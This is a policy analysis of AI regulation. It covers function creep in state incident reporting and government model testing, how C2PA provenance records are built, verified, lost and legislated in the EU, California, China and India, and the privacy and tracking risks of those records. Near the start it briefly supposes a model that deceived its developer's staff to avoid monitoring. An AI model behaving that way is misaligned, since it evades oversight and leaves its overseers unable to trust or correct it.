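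These provisions limit who can see the reports more than what officials can do with them. California may send incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". It must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, but the sharing clause does not limit what the recipient does with the reports. New York's office considers those risks only "at its discretion", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

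If a developer reports that its model deceived the company's staff to avoid monitoring, the state could send the report to an agency deciding whether to buy the model, or to one investigating the company's advertising. Illinois makes the second use especially easy because incident reports go directly to the attorney general, who also enforces consumer law. Under New York's final law, by contrast, developers' reports will go to a new state oversight office instead of the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

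A public-records exemption also does not, by itself, stop a plaintiff from demanding the developer's own copy in a lawsuit, though a judge can limit who sees it. Illinois's law does not let private citizens sue over violations of it, but it preserves their rights under other laws. Fryc cites a case in which following industry standards did not protect a company from punitive damages, because it knew of a remaining risk and failed to warn people. A frank risk summary could be used as evidence that a developer knew of such a risk.

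Ziosi and co-authors argue that SB 53 is meant to inform later policy. If so, legislators who use incident reports to draft a stricter law would be using them as intended, which would not be creep. Using the reports to decide a purchase or an unrelated advertising case would give them a new function.

### Which expansion is most likely

The conditions that favoured creep in the historical cases apply unevenly:

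| Condition | Child protection in frontier laws | Government test results | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can do more than the stated job | Yes, a plan can cover any harm | Yes | Yes |
| New use adds little cost for those deciding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Few organisations control it | No, each legislature must vote | Yes, a few federal agencies | Yes, one or two offices per state |
| An organised group wants the new use | Yes, child safety groups | Probably, security agencies | Probably, other regulators and plaintiffs |
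| No law confines it to its purpose | No, the definition of catastrophic risk does | Unknown | Largely true after the state shares a report |

Wider use of government test results is the most likely expansion, because the agencies involved already have other missions and a new use would not need a public vote. Incident reports meet the conditions about as well, but developers will probably file few of them because the definitions are narrow.

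The main reason to doubt this judgement is that the unpublished framework, or private agreements with developers, may already limit how agencies use the results. Developers have good reason to insist on limits, since the results could reveal trade secrets or help officials restrict developers' sales.

### Purpose limits and their cost to safety

Legislators could limit the use of incident reports to assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The general restriction in the German toll law failed its first court test, which suggests that legislators should name the uses they want to ban, such as purchasing decisions and unrelated investigations. Under these limits, an official who found evidence of another danger might have to ignore it. An exception for threats to life would prevent the worst cases, but officials could interpret it too broadly.

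They could also keep the reports out of civil lawsuits. A 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks does this and also stops regulators from punishing a company based on information they obtained only from its report. The underlying records, such as server logs, remain available as evidence. This protection should make companies more candid, but injured people would lose a useful summary of what went wrong, and developers would have less to fear from a bad incident. Protecting only reports that are complete and on time would be safer.

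Congress could ban agencies from using unreleased models that developers provide for government tests, or flaws found during those tests, for spying or hacking. It could also require a separate written decision for any other new use and have a court or congressional committee review that decision. A strict version might delay a warning about a flaw in hospital software while officials sought permission, so the law should let them alert defenders immediately. The ban would also deny intelligence agencies a tool that might help them detect an attack, which would be their most likely objection.

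## Content provenance: from industry standard to labelling law

Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other organisations founded C2PA in February 2021 to write a common, voluntary standard for recording where media came from. By late 2026 the EU, California, China and India all required AI companies to mark what their systems generate. None of these laws names C2PA, but the European and Californian ones make its standard hard to avoid. A few years earlier, Congress had similarly ordered American phone companies to sign calls using a standard that the industry had written.

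### How an image gets its record

A C2PA record, called a manifest, has three parts: assertions, which are statements about the file; a claim, which lists the assertions; and a signature, which makes any change to the record detectable. Every manifest needs at least two assertions (C2PA, 2025). One describes what someone did to the file, such as creating or editing it, and the other ties the record to that file.

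Suppose someone asks an AI image generator for a picture of a flooded high street, crops it and posts it online:

1. The generator makes the image and writes an assertion that it created the file. C2PA specifies a code for this step, which tells other software that a trained model produced the content.
2. The generator calculates a hash of the image. Changing a single pixel would produce a different hash.
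3. It signs the claim with a private key held by the AI company, and attaches a certificate in which an approved authority vouches for the company.
4. It embeds the manifest in the image file.
5. The user crops the picture in Photoshop, which writes a second manifest describing the crop, with a new hash. The first manifest stays in the file as part of the picture's history.
6. The user uploads the file to a social network. The network can read the manifests and show a label, or it can discard them.

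To check the picture, software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the latest manifest. It then tests the signature with the company's public key and looks up the authority behind the certificate on C2PA's trust list. Certificates expire, so the company can also add a timestamp from a trusted service, which lets people confirm years later that the certificate was valid at signing.

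If the user had cropped the picture in a program that does not support the standard, the hash would no longer match the picture. The mismatch would show that the picture had changed, but not whether the change was a harmless crop or a forgery.

A picture can also pass every check and still mislead. *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next* (Katz, 2026) gives the example of pointing a signing camera at a deepfake on a screen. The camera will truthfully record that it took a photograph. Some newer cameras store depth information that can expose a flat screen, but signing devices can have other flaws. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for its authenticity service after a photographer found a way to make one of its cameras sign an image it had not captured.

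### How records are lost and recovered

Social networks usually shrink and recompress pictures, which often deletes the manifest. This may be unintentional. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* notes that a platform may be using software that does not yet support the standard.

Software can find a lost record in two ways if someone has stored a copy online. The first uses a watermark, which usually contains a short identifier and a pointer to the full manifest, according to a Content Authenticity Initiative explanation. The second uses a fingerprint, which software calculates from the picture's appearance, much as PhotoDNA does, and looks up in a database. A fingerprint adds nothing to the picture, so nobody can remove it, although heavy editing can prevent a match.

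If the flood picture lost its manifest during upload, the network could read the watermark, fetch the stored copy of the manifest and still label the picture as AI-generated. C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls this weaker link a "soft binding", because a fingerprint also matches near-duplicates. If someone edited the picture to add a floating body, the watermark might survive and lead to the record of the original, which had no body. A viewer would have to compare the two pictures to notice the change.

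### The precedent of signed phone calls

Telephone scammers often falsify the number shown on the recipient's screen, a practice called spoofing. The industry responded with a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. Internet engineers wrote the signing protocols, and ATIS, a telecoms standards body, worked with another industry group on how phone companies should use them. In 2018 the industry also set up a body called STI-GA to decide who could sign calls, according to its annual report (STI-GA, 2026).

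The phone company where a call begins signs the caller's number and grades its own knowledge. According to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal from the US communications regulator, the grades work like this:

- **A:** the company knows its customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number.
- **B:** it knows the customer but has not confirmed the right to the number.
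- **C:** it cannot vouch for either, for example because the call came from abroad.

The company that delivers the call checks the signature and can use the grade to help decide whether to block the call or label it as likely spam.

In 2019 the FCC proposed to make signing compulsory if the major phone companies did not adopt it voluntarily by the end of the year. Before that deadline, Congress directed the FCC to require signing within 18 months, through the TRACED Act, signed on 30 December 2019. The FCC's order, summarised in the Federal Register (2020), carried out both its own proposal and the Act. It set a deadline of 30 June 2021, with more time for smaller companies and some others.

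Congress wrote a specific technique for authenticating phone calls, STIR/SHAKEN, into law. The U.S. Code's *Call authentication* defines it as standards "proposed by the information and communications technology industry". Phone companies therefore knew what to build, but the law also created the problem of static references, in which a rule stays tied to an old version of a standard. The FCC still holds the first companies covered by the rule to the versions current on 31 March 2020, and in May 2026 it was asking whether to require newer ones.

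### How many calls carry signatures

On the day of the deadline, the FCC announced success in *STIR/SHAKEN Broadly Implemented Starting Today* (2021), although the announcement covered only the largest companies. Five years later, TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that only 54.8% of calls reaching the company's customers that month were signed, though this was the highest share since it began counting in 2021. TransNexus sells call-signing software to hundreds of phone companies, and its customers may not be typical of the country.

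The GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* lists vulnerabilities in smaller companies' call signing among the problems that have exposed the limits of STIR/SHAKEN. These standards also work only on internet-based networks, so a call that passes through older equipment can lose its signature, much as a picture can lose its manifest during an upload.

Many illegal calls have valid signatures too. The best evidence comes from an industry group that traces suspected illegal calls to their source. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that the originating company had signed 65% of these calls. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or B grade. One company told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls had an A. None of these samples represents all illegal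 calls, and some of the organisations that supplied them want stricter rules or sell related services, but all three suggest that a signature does not guarantee that the caller is honest.

The grades are still somewhat informative. In the August data, robocalls made up 1.6% of calls with an A and 7.8% of calls with a C. But dishonest or careless companies can give their own calls the top grade. The ten companies with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed.

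In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in a primary election. Lingo Telecom had signed 3,978 of these calls with an A, relying on its customer's claim to have the right to use the number. The signatures correctly identified Lingo as the company vouching for the calls, but the number was spoofed.

An AI company or camera maker could likewise sign a false record, through carelessness or because someone deceived it. Signatures are most useful if somebody investigates bad signers and removes them. The FCC has concluded that the phone industry is not doing this well enough. Its May 2026 proposals would require phone companies to vet the businesses that send them calls, and would require the industry's governing body to investigate suspect certificate issuers and report on its enforcement every quarter.

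C2PA opened its own version of this system in 2025, a conformance programme that lists products as conforming only after companies show that they meet its technical and security requirements. Katz points out that Adobe and other major companies that build the signing tools also set the rules and decide whom to trust. If one of C2PA's leading members signed misleading records, the others would have to discipline a business partner.

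### From pledges to labelling laws

In July 2023 the first companies to make voluntary AI commitments to the White House promised to develop watermarks or provenance systems for AI-generated audio and images. The following February, 20 technology companies made similar promises about deceptive election content. The move towards law had already begun by April 2021, when the EU proposed a duty to disclose deepfakes, but the pledges made it harder for companies to argue that marking was impossible.

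| Law | Who must act | Technique | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI providers, and organisations that publish deepfakes or certain AI-written text | Machine-readable marking, with no standard named | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 942 and AB 853 | AI providers, then large platforms, then makers of cameras and recorders | Hidden disclosures that follow industry standards, with none named | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |
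| China's 2025 measures | AI services, platforms, app stores and users | Visible labels and a metadata format set by a national standard | Set by other laws |
| India's 2026 rules | AI tools and social networks | Visible labels, plus permanent metadata or another provenance method | Loss of legal immunity for users' content |

**The EU.** Article 50 separates marking from visible labelling. Providers of generative AI must mark audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them as artificial. Organisations that use these systems must tell people when they publish a deepfake. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU for companies* (2026) describes this too broadly as a duty to label AI-generated content clearly. Much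 AI content needs only the hidden mark, and a private person who posted the flood picture for fun would not have to label it.

The duties began on 2 August 2026. EU negotiators had agreed in May to give systems already on the market until 2 December to meet the marking duty, and that deadline has passed. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. Its first draft, from December 2025, concluded that no single technique was good enough and called for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Following the code helps a company show that it complies, but does not create the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

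California's SB 942, passed in 2024, covers AI providers with more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that identifies the company, the system, the time of creation and the individual file. This disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. Providers must also offer users a visible label and give the public a free tool to check whether their system made a file. Unlike the EU's rules, the law does not cover text, which is much harder to mark because people can copy the words without the file.

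AB 853, passed in 2025, delayed these duties from January to August 2026 and added duties for two other groups. From 1 January 2027, social networks, search engines and similar platforms with more than two million monthly users must detect provenance data and show users what it reveals, and they must not knowingly remove it. From 1 January 2028, makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must set new devices to create provenance records by default, although owners may turn this off.

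Katz notes that the fines accumulate. A single violation that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million. The EU's fines can be much larger, up to €60 million for a company with €2 billion in annual turnover.

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, along with a compulsory national standard. AI services must add a visible label to content that could mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The standard even specifies the size of the text in an image's visible label, which must be at least 5% as high as the image's shorter side.

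Chinese platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label. If they find it, they tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they do not find it but the uploader declares that AI made the content, they label it as possibly AI-generated. If they detect only other traces of AI, they label it as suspected of being AI-generated. The measures contain no fines of their own, so regulators punish breaches under existing laws on cybersecurity and online services.

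India's government amended its rules for online services in February 2026 to cover realistic synthetic audio, images and video. Tools that create such content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or use another provenance method. Social networks with more than five million registered users in India must ask people whether an upload is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label the content if it is. An earlier draft would have required the label to cover at least 10% of a picture, but the government dropped that requirement after companies objected.

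A service that breaks the Indian rules can lose its legal immunity for what users post. If a network knowingly left a defamatory deepfake unlabelled, for instance, the victim could try to hold the network responsible as well as the person who posted it. Such lawsuits could cost a large network far more than a fixed fine, depending on what its users had posted and who sued.

### How a law can favour C2PA without naming it

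California's platform duty covers only provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. An AI company could mark its pictures in a private format and offer its own tool for checking them, but platforms would not have to read or keep the marks, so most people who saw the pictures would never know they were marked. If the company uses C2PA, platforms have to do much of the work of showing the marks to users.

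Platforms also have a reason to choose C2PA, because they must build software that reads the records most AI companies and cameras produce, and no other open standard for signed records has comparable support. Katz reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have indicated they will adopt it, and calls it the leading way to comply with both the European and Californian laws. Katz works for Encypher, which sells provenance technology, but the incentives support that judgement. The EU also requires marking methods to be interoperable as far as technically feasible, which counts against a format that only its maker can read.

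The choice is not yet settled. A court might have to decide whether C2PA counts as an "established" standards body. Midjourney, a popular image generator, had not adopted C2PA by August 2026. A company could also rely mainly on a watermark such as Google's SynthID, but would then need to make a detector widely available. In China, a company has to write metadata in the government's format even if it uses C2PA.

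Leaving the standard unnamed lets companies adopt new versions when the technology is changing quickly. C2PA published version 2.0 of its specification in January 2024. Version 2.1, published that September, addressed all the security flaws that researchers had publicly disclosed. If a law had named version 2.0, as American rules tie phone companies to old versions of STIR/SHAKEN, companies might have had to keep using a version with known flaws until officials updated the reference.

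C2PA's members have gained influence that no legislature openly gave them. They decide which certificate authorities go on the trust list, and a small AI developer that could not get a certificate from one of those authorities would appear to users as an unrecognised signer. A government that named the standard in law would at least have to consider who controls it. Legislators could get most of the benefits of both approaches by leaving the standard unnamed and setting conditions for whoever runs it, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. The FCC already hears appeals from phone companies that lose the right to sign calls, though none had brought one by May 2026.

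### Whether platforms keep and show the records

Most evidence about how platforms label AI-generated content predates the new laws. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a description they had to open. That month Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that five platforms had labelled only about 30% of its 516 test posts of AI-generated content.

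The *Post*'s test used a single video, so it cannot show how often each platform fails. Indicator's larger test measured labels, which platforms can also add using their own detection software, so a label doesn't prove that a platform preserved the C2PA record. Still, several of these platforms belonged to companies that had publicly committed to labelling AI content, and in both tests most of that content reached viewers with no warning. Neither test can show how platforms will behave once California can fine them.

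Anyone will be able to check whether platforms comply with the duty not to strip records. A researcher can upload a signed file, download it again and see whether the manifest is still there. It is harder to check whether users notice or understand the label. A platform might satisfy the law with a small icon that few people open.

Cameras are further behind. Leica sold the first camera with built-in credentials, and Sony, Canon and Google's Pixel 10 phone followed, but Apple has not committed to the standard. Most genuine photographs therefore have no credentials, and a viewer who distrusted everything without them would wrongly reject these photographs. C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without credentials, and adds that it does not want to create a two-tier system. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025) warns that missing credentials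 can nonetheless count against a file. This risk will grow as more cameras add credentials, because files without them will look more suspicious.

### Which duties are likely to spread

More governments will probably require AI companies to mark their output. All four places already require this, and Katz reports that Utah and Washington have passed laws aligned with California's. The duty meets most of the conditions that helped turn voluntary commitments into law in earlier cases. Regulators can check compliance by generating a picture and looking for the mark, and several large companies were adding marks before they had to. Marking everything is also cheaper for a company than working out which pictures will end up in Europe or California, so the practice may spread faster than the laws.

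Anyone who downloads an open-weight image model can usually delete the code that marks its images as AI-generated. California requires providers to make their licensees keep the marking function, but a determined scammer will ignore the licence. If all the main AI companies marked their images, the marks would therefore identify most AI images made by ordinary users, but far fewer of those made by people who want to deceive.

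Duties on platforms are the next most likely to spread, because marks are not much use if they disappear during upload. California, China and India have all adopted such duties. The EU's Article 50 does not, although the Digital Services Act lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the ways the largest platforms can reduce risks. American platforms might use the First Amendment to challenge a duty to display labels, as game companies did with California's law on violent video games. A duty to display facts already in the file should be easier to defend than a ban on selling games, but courts have not settled the question.

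Legal duties on camera makers will probably spread most slowly. They affect people who have nothing to do with AI, require changes to hardware, and raise greater privacy concerns. China, which has the most detailed labelling rules, has not extended them to device makers. But manufacturers rarely want to build a separate phone for one American state. If Apple and its rivals add signing for California in 2028, they may sell the same phones everywhere, and most new cameras could then create provenance records even if no other legislature requires it.

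## Could provenance data be used to identify and track people?

Provenance data can identify people, usually when someone matches it with other records, such as a company's customer list. Governments have been able to do this with pages from colour printers since the 1980s. There appears to be no public case of a government tracing someone through a C2PA record. But C2PA records can hold far more personal information than printer marks, and some labelling laws require identifiers that could lead back to a user.

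### Printer tracking dots

Many colour laser printers cover each page with yellow dots that are less than a millimetre wide and almost invisible on white paper. On one line of Xerox printers, the dots form a repeating grid that records the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing, according to the *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

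According to Quartz's *Computer printers have been quietly embedding tracking codes in documents for decades*, which draws on an interview with retired Xerox researcher Peter Crean, Fuji-Xerox began adding the dots in the mid-1980s, when Japan had a serious counterfeiting problem. No US law required them, but manufacturers cooperated, largely because some countries would have refused to import printers that could not be traced. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* reports that the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, has admitted making a deal with some manufacturers. Government documents that EFF obtained suggest that all the major manufacturers secretly agreed to make prints traceable, but EFF says it does not know whether this is true.

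Xerox told its salespeople not to mention the dots unless a customer asked. After a magazine article drew attention to them in 2004, EFF asked the public for test pages. Its researchers viewed the pages under blue light, which makes yellow dots look black, and compared patterns from different machines. They worked out how to read the code in 2005. TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018) describes a later tool that decodes the dots and anonymises prints, which the university's researchers built using 1,286 pages from 141 printers.

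The dots identify a machine, so to find its owner, police have to ask the manufacturer or a distributor who bought it. By 2004, according to EFF, Dutch railway police had used this method to investigate counterfeit train tickets, so its use was no longer limited to banknotes. Xerox said it identified machines only when someone had used them to print suspected counterfeit currency, but no US law required it to keep to that limit. EFF warned that governments could trace political pamphlets in the same way, but reported no case of this.

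### The Reality Winner case

In 2017 Reality Winner, a US intelligence contractor, leaked a secret National Security Agency (NSA) report to the news site The Intercept. Outside researchers found tracking dots on the copy the site published. As Errata Security (2017) explains, the dots gave the printing time as 6:20 on 9 May, which the NSA could have matched to its own printing logs.

The public record doesn't support the common belief that the dots gave Winner away. *Criminal Complaint* (Garrick, 2017), the FBI's affidavit, never mentions them. It explains that creases in the pages suggested someone had printed the report and carried it out. An audit found that six people had printed it, and only Winner's work computer showed e-mail contact with the news site. emptywheel's *Which Was a More Sensitive Open Secret* suggests that investigators probably used the dots to confirm her identity,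 but acknowledges that nothing official says so. The dots would have been more useful if hundreds of people had printed the report, or if Winner had used a printer whose jobs the NSA did not log.

### What a provenance record can reveal

C2PA requires little personal information but permits a great deal.

| Information | Does C2PA require it? | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Signing certificate | Yes | The company or product that signed, and sometimes one device |
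| Link to the file and its origin | Yes | Which file the record describes, and whether someone created or edited it |
| Details of edits | Partly | Software used, crops and deletions |
| Time | No | When someone took or changed a picture |
| Place | No | Precise coordinates, including altitude |
| Camera and lens | No | The equipment a photographer owns |
| Name or account | No | Who made the file |
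| Requests to outside servers | No | Who signed or checked a file, when, and from which internet address |

Early versions of the standard included a way to name people. C2PA removed it in January 2024, and a separate group soon began developing an optional identity extension. Kaye and Dixon explain that the extension can link a file to a social media account or a government document such as a driving licence. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* correctly states that "no sensitive information is required", but companies that build cameras and software decide which optional details their products add and how easy those additions are to notice.

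Details that seem harmless can also identify someone when combined. If a photographer signs anonymous protest pictures and her public holiday pictures with the same certificate, anyone who finds both can link them. The times and places recorded across a series of pictures could show where she lives, even if no single picture does.

A provenance record can also identify the wrong person. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) notes that C2PA's checks do not cover every part of a file. The identity extension's documentation warns that an attacker might try to attach a victim's identity to illegal content, and calls for systems to prevent this. Police who treated a signature as proof of authorship could accuse an innocent person.

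### Defences and their limits

C2PA's first safeguard is consent. Under its guidance, products should let creators choose whether to include personal details, but C2PA cannot control how every company uses its open standard.

Creators can also redact some information. For example, a newspaper could remove a picture's location but keep the camera model. The record will show that someone removed something, and nobody can redact the list of editing actions. Copies shared before the redaction may still contain the location.

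The watermarks and fingerprints that help platforms recover lost records can also restore records that creators deliberately deleted. Removing the whole record seems safer, and C2PA does not prevent it, but its assessment of possible harms acknowledges that an online database could reattach the record (C2PA, 2024). More reliable recovery therefore leaves creators with less control over their records.

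The remaining defences concern the signature. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, compares several methods:

- **A pseudonymous certificate** lets people create their own certificate without giving a name. All the files they sign with it can still be linked, and no outside authority vouches for them.
- **One-use certificates** give each picture a different certificate, so viewers cannot link two pictures by their signatures. The authority that issued the certificates can still recognise each one.
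- **Unlinkable signatures** let a signer prove a fact, such as membership of a news agency, without revealing which member signed. Even the issuer cannot tell.
- **Zero-knowledge proofs** can do something similar with ordinary certificates, by proving mathematically that an approved one signed the picture without showing which.

Google chose one-use certificates for its Pixel 10 phones. It also decided not to require user accounts when phones request certificates, because requiring them would have created a record linking people to certificates, according to Google (2025). Lynch and Hanna (2025), writing for the company, say that nobody can link the images to each other or to the person who took them. This is a strong design, but it protects users from Google itself only if the company keeps no other information that links requests to phones.

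Paquin has built prototypes of the last two methods. They would help a news agency that feared a court might order it to identify a photographer, because the agency would not know which photographer had signed. But C2PA does not yet support unlinkable signatures, and current software cannot check the zero-knowledge version. Neither method helps much if the agency has only one photographer in the city.

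### The World Privacy Forum and WITNESS reviews

The World Privacy Forum, an American non-profit, published Kaye and Dixon's review in September 2025. Kaye and Dixon spent about 20 months reading C2PA's specifications, following developers' public discussions and interviewing people who had worked with the standard. They found that any system that handles a file can read far more of its provenance record than the label shows ordinary viewers. They did not measure how often products expose personal information or examine C2PA's new conformance programme.

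WITNESS, a human rights group that helps people use video as evidence, launched its report in Geneva in July 2026. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* uses seven invented scenarios to examine how someone could abuse the system, and a companion paper gives the technical research behind them. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes or summarises several of the scenarios:

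- A filmmaker anonymously sends a press freedom group a clip of managers confronting workers. Her editing software has attached her name by default.
- A government passes a law against disinformation and uses provenance records to find a reporter who exposed its misconduct.
- A local news outlet hides its part in an investigation by working with a foreign partner, but the records reveal it.
- A human rights organisation removes names from footage of war crimes. The files still carry the signature of a tool it uses publicly elsewhere, and few others in the region use that tool.

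The last scenario is the most instructive because the organisation took sensible precautions. If only four groups in a region use an app, an official who sees its signature has four suspects, fewer than the six people who printed the NSA report. The filmmaker's case depends more on bad product design. Adobe's Premiere lets users choose to add their identity to a file, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Verified Video*. That is much safer than the hidden default in the scenario.

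C2PA shares many of these concerns. Its 2024 assessment rated loss of anonymity and tracking of viewers as highly likely, and laws forcing journalists to identify themselves as moderately likely. It rated government use of online databases of records to enforce speech restrictions as having low-to-moderate likelihood. These ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements, and they are not fully independent of the WITNESS report, because WITNESS is a member of C2PA and C2PA drew on WITNESS's earlier work.

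Most documented cases involve technology older than C2PA. In 2012 the magazine *Vice* published a photograph of John McAfee, a software entrepreneur hiding from the Belizean police, without removing the coordinates stored in the file. The coordinates revealed that he was in Guatemala. C2PA could make this existing danger worse, because signed coordinates would be harder to dismiss as fake and a database might preserve them after the magazine had deleted them.

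### WITNESS's two routes and the actual laws

WITNESS describes two ways regulation could make surveillance easier. A government could deliberately require creators to identify themselves, or a well-meaning regulator could require provenance records without understanding what else they expose. The laws in China, India, the EU and California differ considerably on both points.

| Law | What the hidden mark must contain | Links to a person | Keeping or deleting data |
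|---|---|---|---|
| China | The AI service's name or code, and a number for the content | Separate rules require services to verify users' real identities | Services must keep logs for at least six months on users who request content without a visible label |
| India | Where feasible, a unique identifier that shows which tool was used | Services must warn users that they may disclose an offender's identity to a victim, as the law allows | Services must keep registration details for 180 days after an account closes |
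| EU | A sign that AI generated or altered the content | None required | The AI Act sets no period, and data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary |
| California | The company, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier | None required | Public checking tools may not reveal or keep personal provenance data |

None of these laws requires a creator's name in the file. China comes closest to the deliberate route because its rules, taken together, could let police identify a creator. If someone used a Chinese AI service to make a satirical picture of an official, the police could read the content number and ask the service who made the picture. The service would already know the user's real name and might have kept a log linking it to the content number. Police could do this without C2PA or any change to the labelling rules.

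India's rules also make identification easier, though partly to help victims. A woman who finds a fake nude image of herself has good reason to want to know who made it. But the same identifier could help a politician find the author of an embarrassing parody, so the author's protection depends on how courts and officials apply the law. Since 2021, India has also required large messaging services to be able to identify the first sender of a message when a court or the government orders it, a requirement WhatsApp has challenged in court.

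The EU's AI Act fits neither route well, because a company can comply with a mark showing only that AI made the picture. Techdirt's headline about journalists who never used AI is a somewhat misleading description of current European law, because the Act does not require anyone to mark ordinary camera footage. In WITNESS's scenario, the filmmaker used C2PA software because her distributors demanded it. But companies could comply with the Act by using software that records more than the Act requires.

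California's law is a better test of whether well-meaning provenance rules could enable tracking. It distinguishes information about a system from information that could reasonably be associated with a particular user, and it protects people who use the public checking tools. But it does not stop an AI company from recording which account generated each unique identifier. A court could then order the company to disclose the account holder's name.

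The state's future requirements for camera makers could also expose people. The required record contains the manufacturer, the model and the time, but no serial number, location or name. However, manufacturers will probably comply by using C2PA, and the law does not require a new certificate for each picture. A manufacturer could therefore comply while giving each camera its own certificate, which would identify the camera much as a serial number identifies a printer.

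### How provenance can protect people

The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Proving Identity in Provenance* argues that letting creators prove who they are is essential for restoring trust online. A broadcaster could sign its real videos so that viewers can recognise fakes carrying its logo. A photographer accused of inventing an atrocity could produce a signed original that records when and where it was taken. A person shown in a deepfake could point to the AI company's mark in the file as evidence that the event never happened. These benefits are substantial, and WITNESS itself calls provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust".

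Most uses of provenance data do not require everyone to be identifiable. A broadcaster wants its name on its videos, while an AI mark can expose a deepfake without showing who made it. The main exception is tracing a deepfake's maker, which requires identifying information that would help the victim but would also help a government find a critic.

Defenders can also fairly say that under most of these laws, the mark identifies the tool and not the person. Printer dots also identified only the tool. This approach protects people well if the mark identifies a model with millions of users, but much less if it identifies one camera or one generated file, because someone may have a list of owners or users.

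### The most likely new use

AI companies' content identifiers meet most of the conditions that favoured function creep in earlier cases. A company can use an identifier to show that AI made a picture, and also to find the account that generated it. The search takes little work once the company has stored the identifier with the account. A few companies generate a large share of AI images, so police or lawyers know which companies to ask. Investigators, people suing over deepfakes and copyright owners all have reasons to want the information.

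The last condition, the lack of a purpose limit, varies by country. The EU's general data protection law restricts new uses of data, although police powers can override it. California's labelling law does not limit how companies use their own logs, and Chinese law makes identification easier. The first requests will probably concern crimes that few people would defend, such as sexual images of children, which were also the first target of BT's Cleanfeed filter. Later requests could use the same search to find people who had made political parodies.

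Camera records are less likely to be used in these ways soon, because they are widely scattered, like the data in crash recorders, and most cameras do not yet create them. That would change if a few companies built large searchable databases of them, since police could then look for every picture taken near a protest.

The long history of printer dots is somewhat reassuring, because few uses beyond fighting counterfeiting are publicly known. But agencies had little reason to reveal other uses, and few people knew enough to ask about them.

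### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on required identity | Governments or platforms making people attach their names | Tracing through devices, accounts or patterns |
| Separate origin and identity records | Identification by everyone who can read a file | Someone with access to both sets of records |
| Unlinkable signatures | Linking files through their certificates | Clues in the picture, its location or the way someone shared it |
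| Retention limits | Searches after a company has deleted its logs | Searches before then, and copies held by others |

The simplest option is to ban requirements that creators identify themselves, which would directly block the deliberate route WITNESS describes. The ban should cover platforms as well as governments, because a platform that let only named creators reach a large audience would have much the same effect as a legal duty. News organisations could still choose to sign their work. But a government determined to identify its critics is unlikely to pass such a ban.

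Keeping origin and identity separate protects people from a wider range of observers. *Semantic Non-Assembly* (2026) describes a registry for camera pictures that stores only a hash of each file and an approximate time, while a separate organisation checks the device. But in versions that let people look up a picture's record later, the server that receives submissions keeps a transaction number. Someone who obtained both that number and the internal records of the organisation that checks devices might still find the device. The two organisations would therefore need to be independent, preferably in different countries.

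Unlinkable signatures offer the strongest technical protection against tracking, but they make abuse harder to stop. If one hacked camera signed hundreds of forgeries, investigators might not be able to tell that the forgeries came from the same device, or to block only that device. Designers could limit how many pictures a device can sign in a day, though this would inconvenience some professional photographers.

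Retention limits are less ambitious and could take effect sooner, because they do not require a new version of C2PA. China's six-month retention period is a minimum, but protecting privacy requires a maximum. If companies deleted the link between an account and a generated file after 30 days, a victim who discovered a deepfake within a week could still ask a court to preserve the evidence, but one who discovered it a year later probably could not identify its maker. Legislators would have to accept that outcome or choose a longer period. California has already banned the operators of checking tools from keeping personal provenance data, and it could also limit how long the companies that generate the images keep their logs.
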